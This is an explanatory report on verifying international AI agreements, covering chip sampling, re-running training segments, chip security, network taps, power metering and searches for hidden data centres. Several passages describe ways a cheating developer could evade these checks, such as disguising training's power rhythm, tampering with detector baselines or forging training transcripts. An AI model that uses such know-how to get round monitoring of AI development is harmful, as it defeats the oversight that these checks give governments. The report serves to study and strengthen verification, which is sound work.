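The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the general gap at about three months on 3 December, measured from the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the gap in hacking was six to seven months. Earlier in 2026, Alexander expected open models to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held.

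If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the gap Epoch AI measured, one with the hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra would appear around March or April 2027. It could easily come later, because benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities and Astra may be harder to match than its predecessors. But a government that learns of a rival's dangerous model may have only about half a year before many others have something similar, whatever the rival's inspectors and guards do.

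Plan A would deal with this by banning the training of new open-weight models starting in 2030. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, though he doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion to train.

### Which nuclear tools carry over

If neither chips nor weights behave quite like plutonium, some of the IAEA's other methods may still be useful. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, went through 24 of the agency's tools and looked for an AI equivalent of each, both for the development of models and for compute. She judged each one by four kinds of feasibility:

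- technical: how complex it would be to build
- institutional: whether one country or organisation could do it alone
- political: who would be interested, willing and able to do it
- temporal: whether it could be ready within about a year or would take much longer

She discusses three tools in detail, and rates their general feasibility high, medium and low.

The high rating goes to a counterpart of the agency's Open Source Information System, a database of public material about nuclear activities. Software searches for keywords twice a day, collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts, and labels each item by country, facility and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle. Analysts then confirm or discard each item, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. A version for AI could hold model announcements, research papers, patents and shipping records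 for chips. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly when the rules only require annual reports. AI developers already publish safety documents with their models, and could add summaries of compute use, incidents and outside audits. Krawec thinks the threat of legislation might encourage them to do so, but the scheme would depend on their continued goodwill.

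The tool Krawec rates low is the one closest to material accountancy. Nuclear plants give the International Atomic Energy Agency an itemised list of all their material, and data centres could similarly submit a confidential list of their chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound but objects that no international body has the power to demand such a list.

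Krawec therefore generally gives higher ratings to the sources that provide weaker evidence. A public database is easy to build, but a developer can keep its most important work out of the news. A hardware inventory that inspectors can check would be much harder to evade. Krawec proposes combining sources, as the IAEA does when it compares a state's declarations with the agency's own measurements and with public information. A developer that hides a shipment of chips from one source may fail to hide it from another.

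### The case against the nuclear analogy

In a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval Politika published in Russian, the nuclear specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche argue that nuclear material is far easier to track and account for than the components of AI. *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, Digi24's Romanian summary of the essay, adds that AI models can be copied, transferred and adapted. Panda and LaRoche also argue that governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI and move faster than governments can regulate. The comparison they criticise is common, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from one technology for the other.

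The point about tracking is right for weights but only partly right for chips. Chips are easier to count than plutonium dissolved in a tank. The harder problem is deciding how many chips would have to go missing for the loss to matter.

Panda and LaRoche's historical argument is more damaging to hopes for a registry. They think people give the nuclear system too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland gave up theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build bombs and did. If they are right, even perfect accounts of the world's chips would restrain a determined government only if somebody was willing to act on them.

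Particular methods may still be worth borrowing. Panda and McKeon consider verification one of the areas where nuclear experience offers useful guidance. An article in War on the Rocks likewise describes the analogy with arms control as "methodological, not strategic". It takes questions from arms control, such as what an inspector must observe, who has to reveal it and what else they reveal by doing so. Krawec's study also focuses on methods and takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

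LaRoche and Panda argue in the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A hardware inventory could also start at the national level, since no world body can demand one but a government can require it of data centres on its territory. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose the AI chips they import and the power they use.

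## How could an inspector check what a declared data centre is training?

Even a complete list of a data centre's chips doesn't show what they are computing. An inspector walking through the halls sees racks, cables and fans, which look the same whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a hacking model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without an array of tools. Inspectors would need such tools for workload verification, which means checking what computation a set of chips performed.

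Suppose a developer declares that 60,000 of its 100,000 chips are training a new model and the other 40,000 are running older models for customers. Baker and colleagues divide the inspector's job into four checks:

- The developer did the declared work in the way it declared.
- That work obeys the rules, for example because the new model scores below an agreed mark.
- The chips in known data centres did no other large-scale work.
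- The developer has no other large clusters of chips.

A cheater has to defeat only one of these checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest one. The last check takes inspectors outside the declared data centre and needs different methods. For the other three, Baker and colleagues describe three technical "layers": security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running part of the declared work. They add three more that rely on staff and intelligence agencies.

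### Snapshots and sampled chips

Many of these ideas come from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way for inspectors to examine a chip and find out whether it took part in a forbidden training run. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes of their snapshots and ask for the transcripts of the runs that produced them. The inspectors and the developer then securely re-run part of the training to confirm that it leads to those weights. If no declared run accounts for a snapshot, the chip has probably done undeclared work.

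Sampling works here much as it does for missing chips. If 1% of the chips took part in a forbidden run, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspectors need almost the same number of checks for 50,000 chips as for a million. But this number assumes that checking a chip used in a violation always reveals the violation. If a check reveals it only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding a violation, and inspectors need about 600 to get back to 95%.

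Short runs are harder to catch. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, 1,000 of the 100,000 chips could do 10²² FLOP of extra training on hacking data in about seven hours. If each chip saves one snapshot a day at a random moment, only about 29% of those 1,000 chips will have a snapshot from the forbidden run, and the chance that 300 checks find such a snapshot falls to about 58%. More frequent snapshots would help, but they would take up more storage and interrupt the chips' work more often.

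Shavit acknowledged that his scheme can't cover small training runs or consumer hardware, and that by 2023 companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features the scheme requires. He also assumed that cheats would break the rules only if they could still appear to obey them. A government willing to expel the inspectors can ignore the system, though the expulsion would itself be a warning.

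### Re-running part of the work

Inspectors can check a declared training run by redoing small parts of it. The developer hands over a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Inspectors pick random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeat the training between them on hardware that both sides trust, and see whether the result matches the later checkpoint.

Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP has 1,000 segments of equal size and the developer has falsified 100 of them. An inspector who re-runs 29 random segments has a 95% chance of picking at least one false one. But this takes 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 84 days on a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips. If the developer saves 100,000 checkpoints instead, re-running 29 of the shorter segments takes only about 20 hours, but the checkpoints for a model with 400 billion parameters fill about 80 petabytes.

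A cheater may need to falsify only one segment. For example, he could join the end of a secret run to the beginning of a declared one, and an inspector who checked 29 of 1,000 segments would have a 3% chance of finding the join. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend also running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

A dishonest developer could also start from weights he already has and construct training data that seem to lead to them. To make this harder, inspectors can require the developer to start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a verifiably random order. They can also check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently, as a genuine checkpoint should. More crudely, the developer could submit training code that copies finished weights from a data file, so inspectors have to examine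 the code too. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences, and someone may find an attack that gets past all of them.

Reinforcement learning causes a more serious problem. The model produces much of its data during training, so nobody can fix a random order for the data in advance. Inspectors would have to check separately how the model generated the data. Re-running is therefore weakest at the stage where a model may gain much of its hacking skill.

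Even an honest developer's results may not repeat exactly. The order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits, and so can software updates. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites a notice from the software company Red Hat that a standard mathematical library gives slightly different results from one version to the next. Inspectors can remove these differences or allow for them. Baker and colleagues think developers could remove the chips' random variation with little overhead for inference (running a finished model). For training, they cite experiments in which the variation between honest runs was small compared with the signs of cheating.

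The two sides also need a place to re-run the computations. In one design, the inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the developer controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. Nobody has yet built such a cluster for use between rival states.

### Security features in the chips

The most direct evidence of what a data centre is training would come from its chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could record each job and sign a certificate stating which code, data and weights the chip used. If the chip also keeps a protected count of its certificates, the developer can't delete one without leaving a gap in the numbering.

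Inspectors then have to trust the company that designed the chip, the factory that made it and the protection of its secret signing key. A rival government may trust none of these. It could take random chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the published design under an electron microscope, but this is slow, expensive and hard to do completely.

Such features have a discouraging record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security module made by Intel. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in similar technologies from Intel and AMD. Attackers with a government's resources would probably find more.

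Some recent chips have some of the features inspectors need, but nobody can add the missing ones to a finished chip or repair a flaw in its circuits. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Even if the chips were perfectly secure, the system software would have to recognise model weights that a developer had disguised as something else, and that problem is also unsolved.

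### Taps on the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. A network tap is a separate device that copies some of this traffic, so inspectors can compare it with the traffic the declared work should produce. Inspectors have to trust the tap but not the chips. The developer has to trust the tap too, because one that could send data out could be used for espionage. Both sides can examine its design.

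How much inspectors could see depends on where they place the tap. A tap between individual chips would show them nearly everything, but these links carry about a terabyte a second and use proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign. Links between servers are slower and more standardised, so existing data centres could add taps there more easily, but much of the chips' communication never reaches them. Even at 100 gigabytes a second, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so inspectors would have to store a random sample. They would also need the keys to any encrypted traffic. Nobody yet knows how to prove from such a sample that a cluster ran only the declared program.

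In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about a related device, a secure processor that sits beside each AI chip, saves copies of the chip's memory and can control which other chips it exchanges data with. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected the strongest versions to need redesigned hardware around the chip.

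Recent designs try to simplify the job by moving the network tap to the edge of the data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a device on the data centre's external connection hashes and timestamps all incoming and outgoing traffic. If inspectors later ask, the developer has to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a similar method, in which the developer stores the original data and inspectors choose random parts of it to examine in a secure environment. Neither side has to reveal much, since the inspectors hold only hashes until they ask to examine the data.

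A network tap at the edge of the data centre would work well for checking the 40,000 chips that serve customers, because every question and answer passes through it. It would be less effective at detecting hidden training, because a training run can use data already in the building and send nothing out for weeks. Inspectors may see no unexplained traffic until somebody moves the finished model or starts to use it, so they need another way to detect that the chips have been in use.

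### Compute accounting

The third layer includes sensors outside the chips, such as power meters, the simplest kind. These can be fairly cheap, can be added to existing data centres and don't depend on reports from the developer's chips. Inspectors have to trust the meters and make sure no cable bypasses them. Inspectors can then try compute accounting, which compares the computation a data centre could have done with the computation its declared work explains.

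Suppose a data centre can perform 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP a month and the declared work explains 92% of that. Over a year, the unexplained part is

0.08 × 1.04 × 10²⁶ × 12 ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer could save a secret model's weights at the end of each month and resume training it the next, staying within an 8% tolerance throughout.

The hypothetical reprocessing plant described earlier had a similar problem, with an uncertainty of ten significant quantities a year. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, so inspectors may find it, but computation they cannot account for may never have happened, because the chips may have been idle or running inefficient code. AI chips can achieve anything from less than 1% to about 90% of their top speed, depending on the work. An honest developer with inefficient code can therefore look the same to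 inspectors as one that is cheating and blames inefficiency.

The tolerance would also have to shrink every year as training methods became more efficient. Baker and colleagues therefore expect sensors outside the chips to be most useful in the early years of an agreement, or for longer if society becomes better at defending itself.

Power readings alone leave a much larger gap than 8%. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much energy Nvidia's A100 chips use for different kinds of arithmetic. The most energy-intensive operations they tested used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, so the same amount of energy can correspond to very different amounts of computing. A cheating operator can do the declared work efficiently and use the saved energy for undeclared work.

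The researchers calculated the most hidden work that a power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case it was 116%, which is possible because the hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs twice as fast. This upper limit assumes that everything favours the cheat at once, but a schedule they constructed still hid at least 41%. In the example, that would be enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks.

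The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work with the chips in the same operating state. That is slightly better than the 8% in the example, but it would still leave about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP unexplained in a year. The measurements come from single chips of an older type, and a whole data centre has cooling systems and other equipment that make the readings harder to interpret.

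### Recognising training by its power use

A meter can also record how power use changes over time. During training, the chips calculate at high power, pause to exchange results, and start again, about once a second in a large run. Power use is much less regular when the chips are serving customers.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a single meter for a whole facility could detect this rhythm. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

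They then tried eight ways to hide the training. The only one that worked well was varying the amount of work between exchanges so much that the rhythm almost disappeared. In its strongest form, this hid training in 73% of five-minute periods, but a test that added up the evidence over a day still caught 87% of the runs. In small experiments with real training, the disguised schedules also needed 93% to 267% more compute to produce an equally good model.

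These results are encouraging, but the data-centre readings came from a mathematical model, and the researchers had not checked their simulated customer traffic against real measurements. A developer could also smooth out the rhythm by putting a large battery between the meter and the chips. Inspectors would then have to meter the battery or take readings closer to the chips. In the example, the developer openly uses 60,000 chips for training, so inspectors would learn nothing new from an alarm that training is under way.

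A more detailed method compares the current the chips draw with recordings of the current drawn during declared work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and trained a detector only on recordings of permitted activity. He then hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary use of a model. The detector caught all of them, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

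One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. Either way, inspectors would need a good method for combining alarms from many chips, and Kimpson tested only one chip at a time. His model was also tiny, with 168 million parameters.

An operator who can influence the recordings used to set the detector's alarm level can hide training from it. Adding a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of recordings completely hid one type of disguised training. The detector raised no extra alarms afterwards, so inspectors would not have known it had stopped working. Inspectors would have to watch the operator closely while making the recordings, and later run known examples of hidden training to check that the alarm still went off.

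An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may turn out to be a harmless mistake. He also cites two 2026 studies, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, of detectors designed specifically to identify training, which did so with 97% and 98% accuracy. When operators used disguises the detectors had not learned, detection rates fell to between 43% and 88% in the hardest cases, though a second test by Gargiulo and Kulp raised their rate back to at least 98%.

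### Did the score come from the declared model?

Suppose the inspectors are satisfied that the developer is training the model it declared. The developer then reports that the half-trained model scored 45 on a hacking test, below the alert threshold of 60. The inspectors want to confirm that the score came from this model, but the developer doesn't want to show them the weights.

Inspectors could test a model in three steps. First, the developer registers a hash of the weights, which the inspectors can compare with snapshots from the training chips if those exist. Next, the developer loads the encrypted weights into a secure computer that neither side can look inside, and the computer checks them against the registered hash. Finally, the computer runs test software that both sides have approved and releases only the digitally signed score.

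Chip makers call this kind of protected processing confidential computing, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support it. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AISI used such technology to run confidential safety tests in a pilot project with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says it can be used today on a limited scale for less sensitive computations, but that extremely sensitive ones would require serious investment. For rival governments, a jointly guarded cluster would be safer than relying on Nvidia's protections.

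A sealed computer also limits elicitation, because evaluators can't see the detailed results they would use to choose better prompts and tools. If they see more, they may learn the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI auditor could design new tests inside the sealed environment and have its memory wiped afterwards. Both sides would have to trust the auditor.

Cryptographic proofs may eventually replace the sealed computer. In November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that it built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. FlashProve produces a proof that a particular model gave a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a test on a 400-billion-parameter model. The proof for a 1,024-token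 request was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checked it in 17 seconds.

Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. One H100 could prove about 110 tokens a second. If that rate held for longer texts, proving the 10 million tokens assumed earlier for one attempt to find a software flaw would take one H100 about 25 hours.

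The proof applies to a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't behave exactly like the usual version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from the usual version matched the whole-number version's first choice at every word. A developer would have to test the whole-number version, or inspectors would have to accept a looser match, which proves less.

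Even a 94-fold overhead may be acceptable for an occasional audit of a few thousand replies. But neither a proof nor a sealed computer can show that the test was good. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work says that in 2026 AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical on chips that aren't needed for them. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still serve customers, because sending text takes little bandwidth. But a group would struggle to join a large training run, because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model.

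If each group had an outside connection of 100 megabits a second, it could send text to about 30,000 users at once, by the figures used earlier. A full set of updates for a model with 400 billion parameters is about 800 gigabytes and would take almost 18 hours to send, but ordinary training needs such an exchange about once a second. A single group working alone would take more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

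In the example, the developer could put its 40,000 customer-serving chips into such groups, and inspectors could concentrate on the 60,000 that do the training. The inspectors would need to check the cabling and continue to monitor it, but wouldn't have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart think the method needs only minor changes to existing technology.

Slowing the connections between groups of chips may not prevent training, because developers are learning to train with less communication. If the groups exchanged updates only once every 500 steps and compressed them a hundredfold, each exchange would take about 11 minutes. If each step took one second, training would take a little more than twice as long as with fast links, which a determined government might accept. Inspectors could respond by slowing the connections further, but the data centre would then serve fewer customers.

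The limits do little to prevent small amounts of extra training. The distillation example from earlier, at 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, would take one group about two hours. Reinforcement learning is also easier to divide up than pre-training, because separate groups can run the model on tasks and send back only the results. Someone could therefore give an existing model new hacking skills without exceeding the limits.

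They would also inconvenience honest developers. Loading a new 800-gigabyte model would take 18 hours, services that produce video would need much faster connections, and a company couldn't switch its chips to training while customers slept. MIRI would prefer chips that can run models but can't train them. Companies already sell chips specialised for running models, but MIRI warns that a determined state might still manage to train models on them.

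### Which methods are ready?

Most of this technology is still at the research stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, re-running, sensors and cryptographic proofs, and how to make them work under real-world constraints. The ratings below are for inspections of a government that is trying to cheat. Several methods would be useful sooner for inspecting a company that mostly wants to obey the law.

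| Method | Rating | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to inspect chips, cabling and power supplies | Usable now | The developer has to let inspectors in, and they can't see what the chips compute |
| Confidential tests of a declared model | Usable now for less sensitive models; needs development between rivals | Security of current chips; quality of the tests |
| Limits on links between chips | Needs development | Training methods that need less communication |
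| Partial re-running | Needs development | Forged transcripts, reinforcement learning, and the lack of a trusted cluster |
| Power meters and current probes | Needs development | Tests so far used single chips or simulations |
| Taps between servers or at the edge of a data centre | Needs development | Much of the training traffic stays out of sight |
| Cryptographic proofs of single replies | Needs development | 72 to 94 times the normal chip time |
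| Taps on every link between chips | Speculative | Redesigned hardware, and no way yet to reconstruct the program |
| Complete work records from the chips themselves | Speculative | Chips secure enough to resist a government |
| Cryptographic proof of a whole frontier training run | Speculative | Far too much extra computation |

The methods that need development could support one another. Re-running shows how much power the declared work should use, which makes a power meter far more informative. Metering in turn limits how much spare computation a cheat can use to forge a transcript. A combination might work even before any of its parts is reliable alone, but nobody has yet tested one in a working data centre against a team trying to beat it.

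Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who stay on site, keep the keys to the meter cabinets and choose without notice which segments to re-run can manage with simpler devices than those who visit twice a year.

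## How could a hidden training programme be found?

Inspectors could run every check described so far at a developer's declared data centres, find nothing wrong, and still miss a second programme in a building nobody had told them about. Iraq hid part of its bomb programme in a similar way. Somebody has to look for undeclared sites as well, mostly without help from the country that may be hiding one.

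*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect forbidden training runs or data centres and sorts them by the access they need.

| Access needed | Method | What it might show | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Satellite and aerial images | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | The IAEA plans inspections with satellite images |
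| None | Whistleblowers | Whatever insiders know | US rewards for reporting financial fraud |
| None | Energy monitoring | Large power use that no declared site explains | Economists compare China's growth figures with its energy use |
| None | Customs data | More chips entering a region than its declared sites need | US checks on what buyers do with exported arms |
| None | Financial intelligence | Unexplained purchases of AI hardware | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions |
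| The country's permission | Data-centre inspections | Number and type of chips, logs of their work | 18 inspections a year under the New START missile treaty |
| The country's permission | Chip-factory inspections | How many chips a country can make | Inspections of chemical plants |
| The country's permission | Inspections of AI developers | Code, training records, staff concerns | IAEA inspections |
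| Rules for chip makers | Location tracking | Chips outside declared sites | Tracking of prescription drugs |
| Rules for chip makers | Automatic reports from chips | Forbidden uses | Nvidia graphics chips that recognised cryptocurrency mining |

The first five methods matter most in a search for hidden sites, because a government with a secret data centre won't invite inspectors to it, and millions of chips already in use lack the features that the last two methods require. But Wasil and colleagues concede that the methods needing no permission work poorly against a determined effort at concealment, so they recommend combining several. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of finding a site, they would have a 78% chance of finding it between them. The real figure would probably be lower, because a small site is harder to photograph and also uses less power, so two of the methods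 would tend to fail together.

### How large would a hidden site be?

Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), including the equipment around them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, put it at about 150 MW. A figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip lies between the two:

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 MW

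At the chip speed assumed earlier, such a site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. A site with a tenth of the chips draws a tenth of the power and takes ten times as long. The last two columns show what happens if the compute needed for the same capability falls by two-thirds each year, as in the earlier example.

| Chips | Power | Time needed today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
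| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 11 months |

A smaller site is harder to see, but it has to run for longer, which gives searchers more chances to find it. Suppose they have a 30% chance each month of finding the 100,000-chip site and a 10% chance of finding the 10,000-chip site. They would find the large site during its training run 30% of the time and the small site 63% of the time, because the small site runs for nine and a half months.

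This advantage disappears quickly as training becomes more efficient. The chance of finding the 10,000-chip site before it finishes training would fall to about 28% in a year and about 10% in two years. Searchers who ignored 1,000-chip sites today because nobody would spend eight years training a model would have to start looking for them within about two years.

Searchers could also find the large site while it is being built. If they had the same 30% chance each month during one year of construction, they would find about 99% of such sites before training began. These monthly chances are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a search that starts with construction has far better odds than one that starts with training.

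### What satellites and power records can show

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so most large data centres have conspicuous cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* explains that this equipment helps identify a data centre with 10,000 chips, because the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres yet needs a row of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or a hospital.

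A classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 fits this pattern. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. Four is a small number, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its estimate of the smallest detectable site rests on this one analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody was trying to hide the sites in this test. The paper concludes that if a government actively conceals its data centres, searchers can't rule out hidden ones with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

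Power records also become less useful for finding data centres below about the same size. Scher and Thiergart use an estimate of around 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 MW, with a plausible range of 335 to 1,325. A team that could investigate 100 sites a year might check 500 in five years, but it would need at least a century to check the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres that use more than 0.1 MW. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, so searchers would still have to check what a site with high power use was doing. A government could also generate its own power on site, which would leave less evidence in public grid records.

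Teague and colleagues judged the seabed a comparatively unlikely place for a large secret training programme, mainly because training clusters need constant hands-on repair. They expect an undersea data centre to be most visible during construction, when it would need specialised shipyards and cable-laying vessels.

### Data centres found from public evidence

Civilian researchers already locate AI data centres without special access. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff start from news reports, company announcements and social media posts, then search satellite images and local permit databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data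 centre in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

They look for three things together: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then estimate the power available to the computers from the cooling:

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. Where they had another estimate of computer power to compare against, the method's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate. They expect 80% of their power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 14 MW, that means a range of 10 to 20 MW, or roughly 7,000 to 14,000 chips.

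The method can also go badly wrong. When Epoch AI mistook one type of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its estimate came to 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, has no external cooling equipment, although Epoch AI estimates it holds the equivalent of 818,000 H100s. Nobody could overlook a campus that large, but someone looking only for cooling equipment would not recognise it as a data centre.

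On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. This coverage is a poor guide to the chance of finding a hidden site, because most known sites belong to companies that announced them, and many of the missing ones are probably too small or obscure for anyone to have looked into yet.

Satellite images are better for checking a known project than for finding a hidden one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures".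 In Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site, which had been offered permits for 15. The Federation concludes that ordinary satellite images are good for tracking construction but poor for finding unknown data centres or following their daily operation.

Infrared images may help searchers see whether a data centre is running from day to day. In December 2025 SatVu (2025), which sells thermal images taken from space, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas. The company says the image shows activity in the cooling systems and substations. If this works at other sites, searchers could tell a working data centre from an empty shell, but they still couldn't tell whether it was training AI or mining bitcoin.

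### Chips that nobody can place

Another approach is to look for missing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. According to the paper, more work would probably account for many of these, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

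That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists. The limit is far too high to be reassuring, because a site with 10,000 chips would need only 1% of the untraced chips, or 0.05% of the world's stock. It is also possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is.

Some chip smuggling certainly happens, and American prosecutors have brought criminal cases over it. It makes both customs and financial records less useful, because the paperwork lists the wrong buyer or the wrong country. A government that seems to have too few chips for a secret project may therefore have enough. The million untraced chips give a sense of how much smuggling could go unnoticed, but they are a poor estimate of the actual amount. Most of them may belong to honest small companies, and some chips with a known first buyer may have been resold.

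Investigators can look for hidden training programmes by gathering information from the trade in smuggled AI chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that police could pose as buyers or sellers of chips, or infiltrate smuggling networks in other ways. A smuggler's customer list could lead investigators to a data centre that looks ordinary from above.

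### Training spread over several sites

A programme could also divide its chips among several sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have the same total computing power as one site with 10,000, but each draws only 1.4 MW, well below the level at which satellite images and power records can reveal a site. Slow connections between the sites would lengthen the training run, perhaps to about twice the normal time if the programme used the communication-saving methods described earlier. This would give searchers more time, but each site would be much harder to recognise.

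More sites also mean more chances of a mistake. If searchers had a 3% chance of finding each of the ten sites, they would have a 26% chance of finding at least one, and that site's network connections and staff might lead them to the others. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and records of where each chip is to work even when training is spread over fairly small clusters, since neither depends on how a building looks.

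It is unclear how soon decentralised training will matter. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 of the "growing success" of decentralised AI development. Meta's Prometheus occupies more than one site, though Meta is building it openly and each part is large. But companies that can choose are still putting more and more chips in one place. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the leading data centres of mid-2024 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and two now planned by Meta and Microsoft would each have the equivalent of about 5 million. This suggests that spreading out a frontier training run still has real drawbacks, though a government that cared more about secrecy than speed might accept them.

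### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A hidden data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers, hardware suppliers and AI researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues propose three layers of verification based on people. Staff can report violations, reveal them by accident in interviews, or be targeted by another country's intelligence services. These layers need no new technology, so they could begin sooner than most methods for checking chips.

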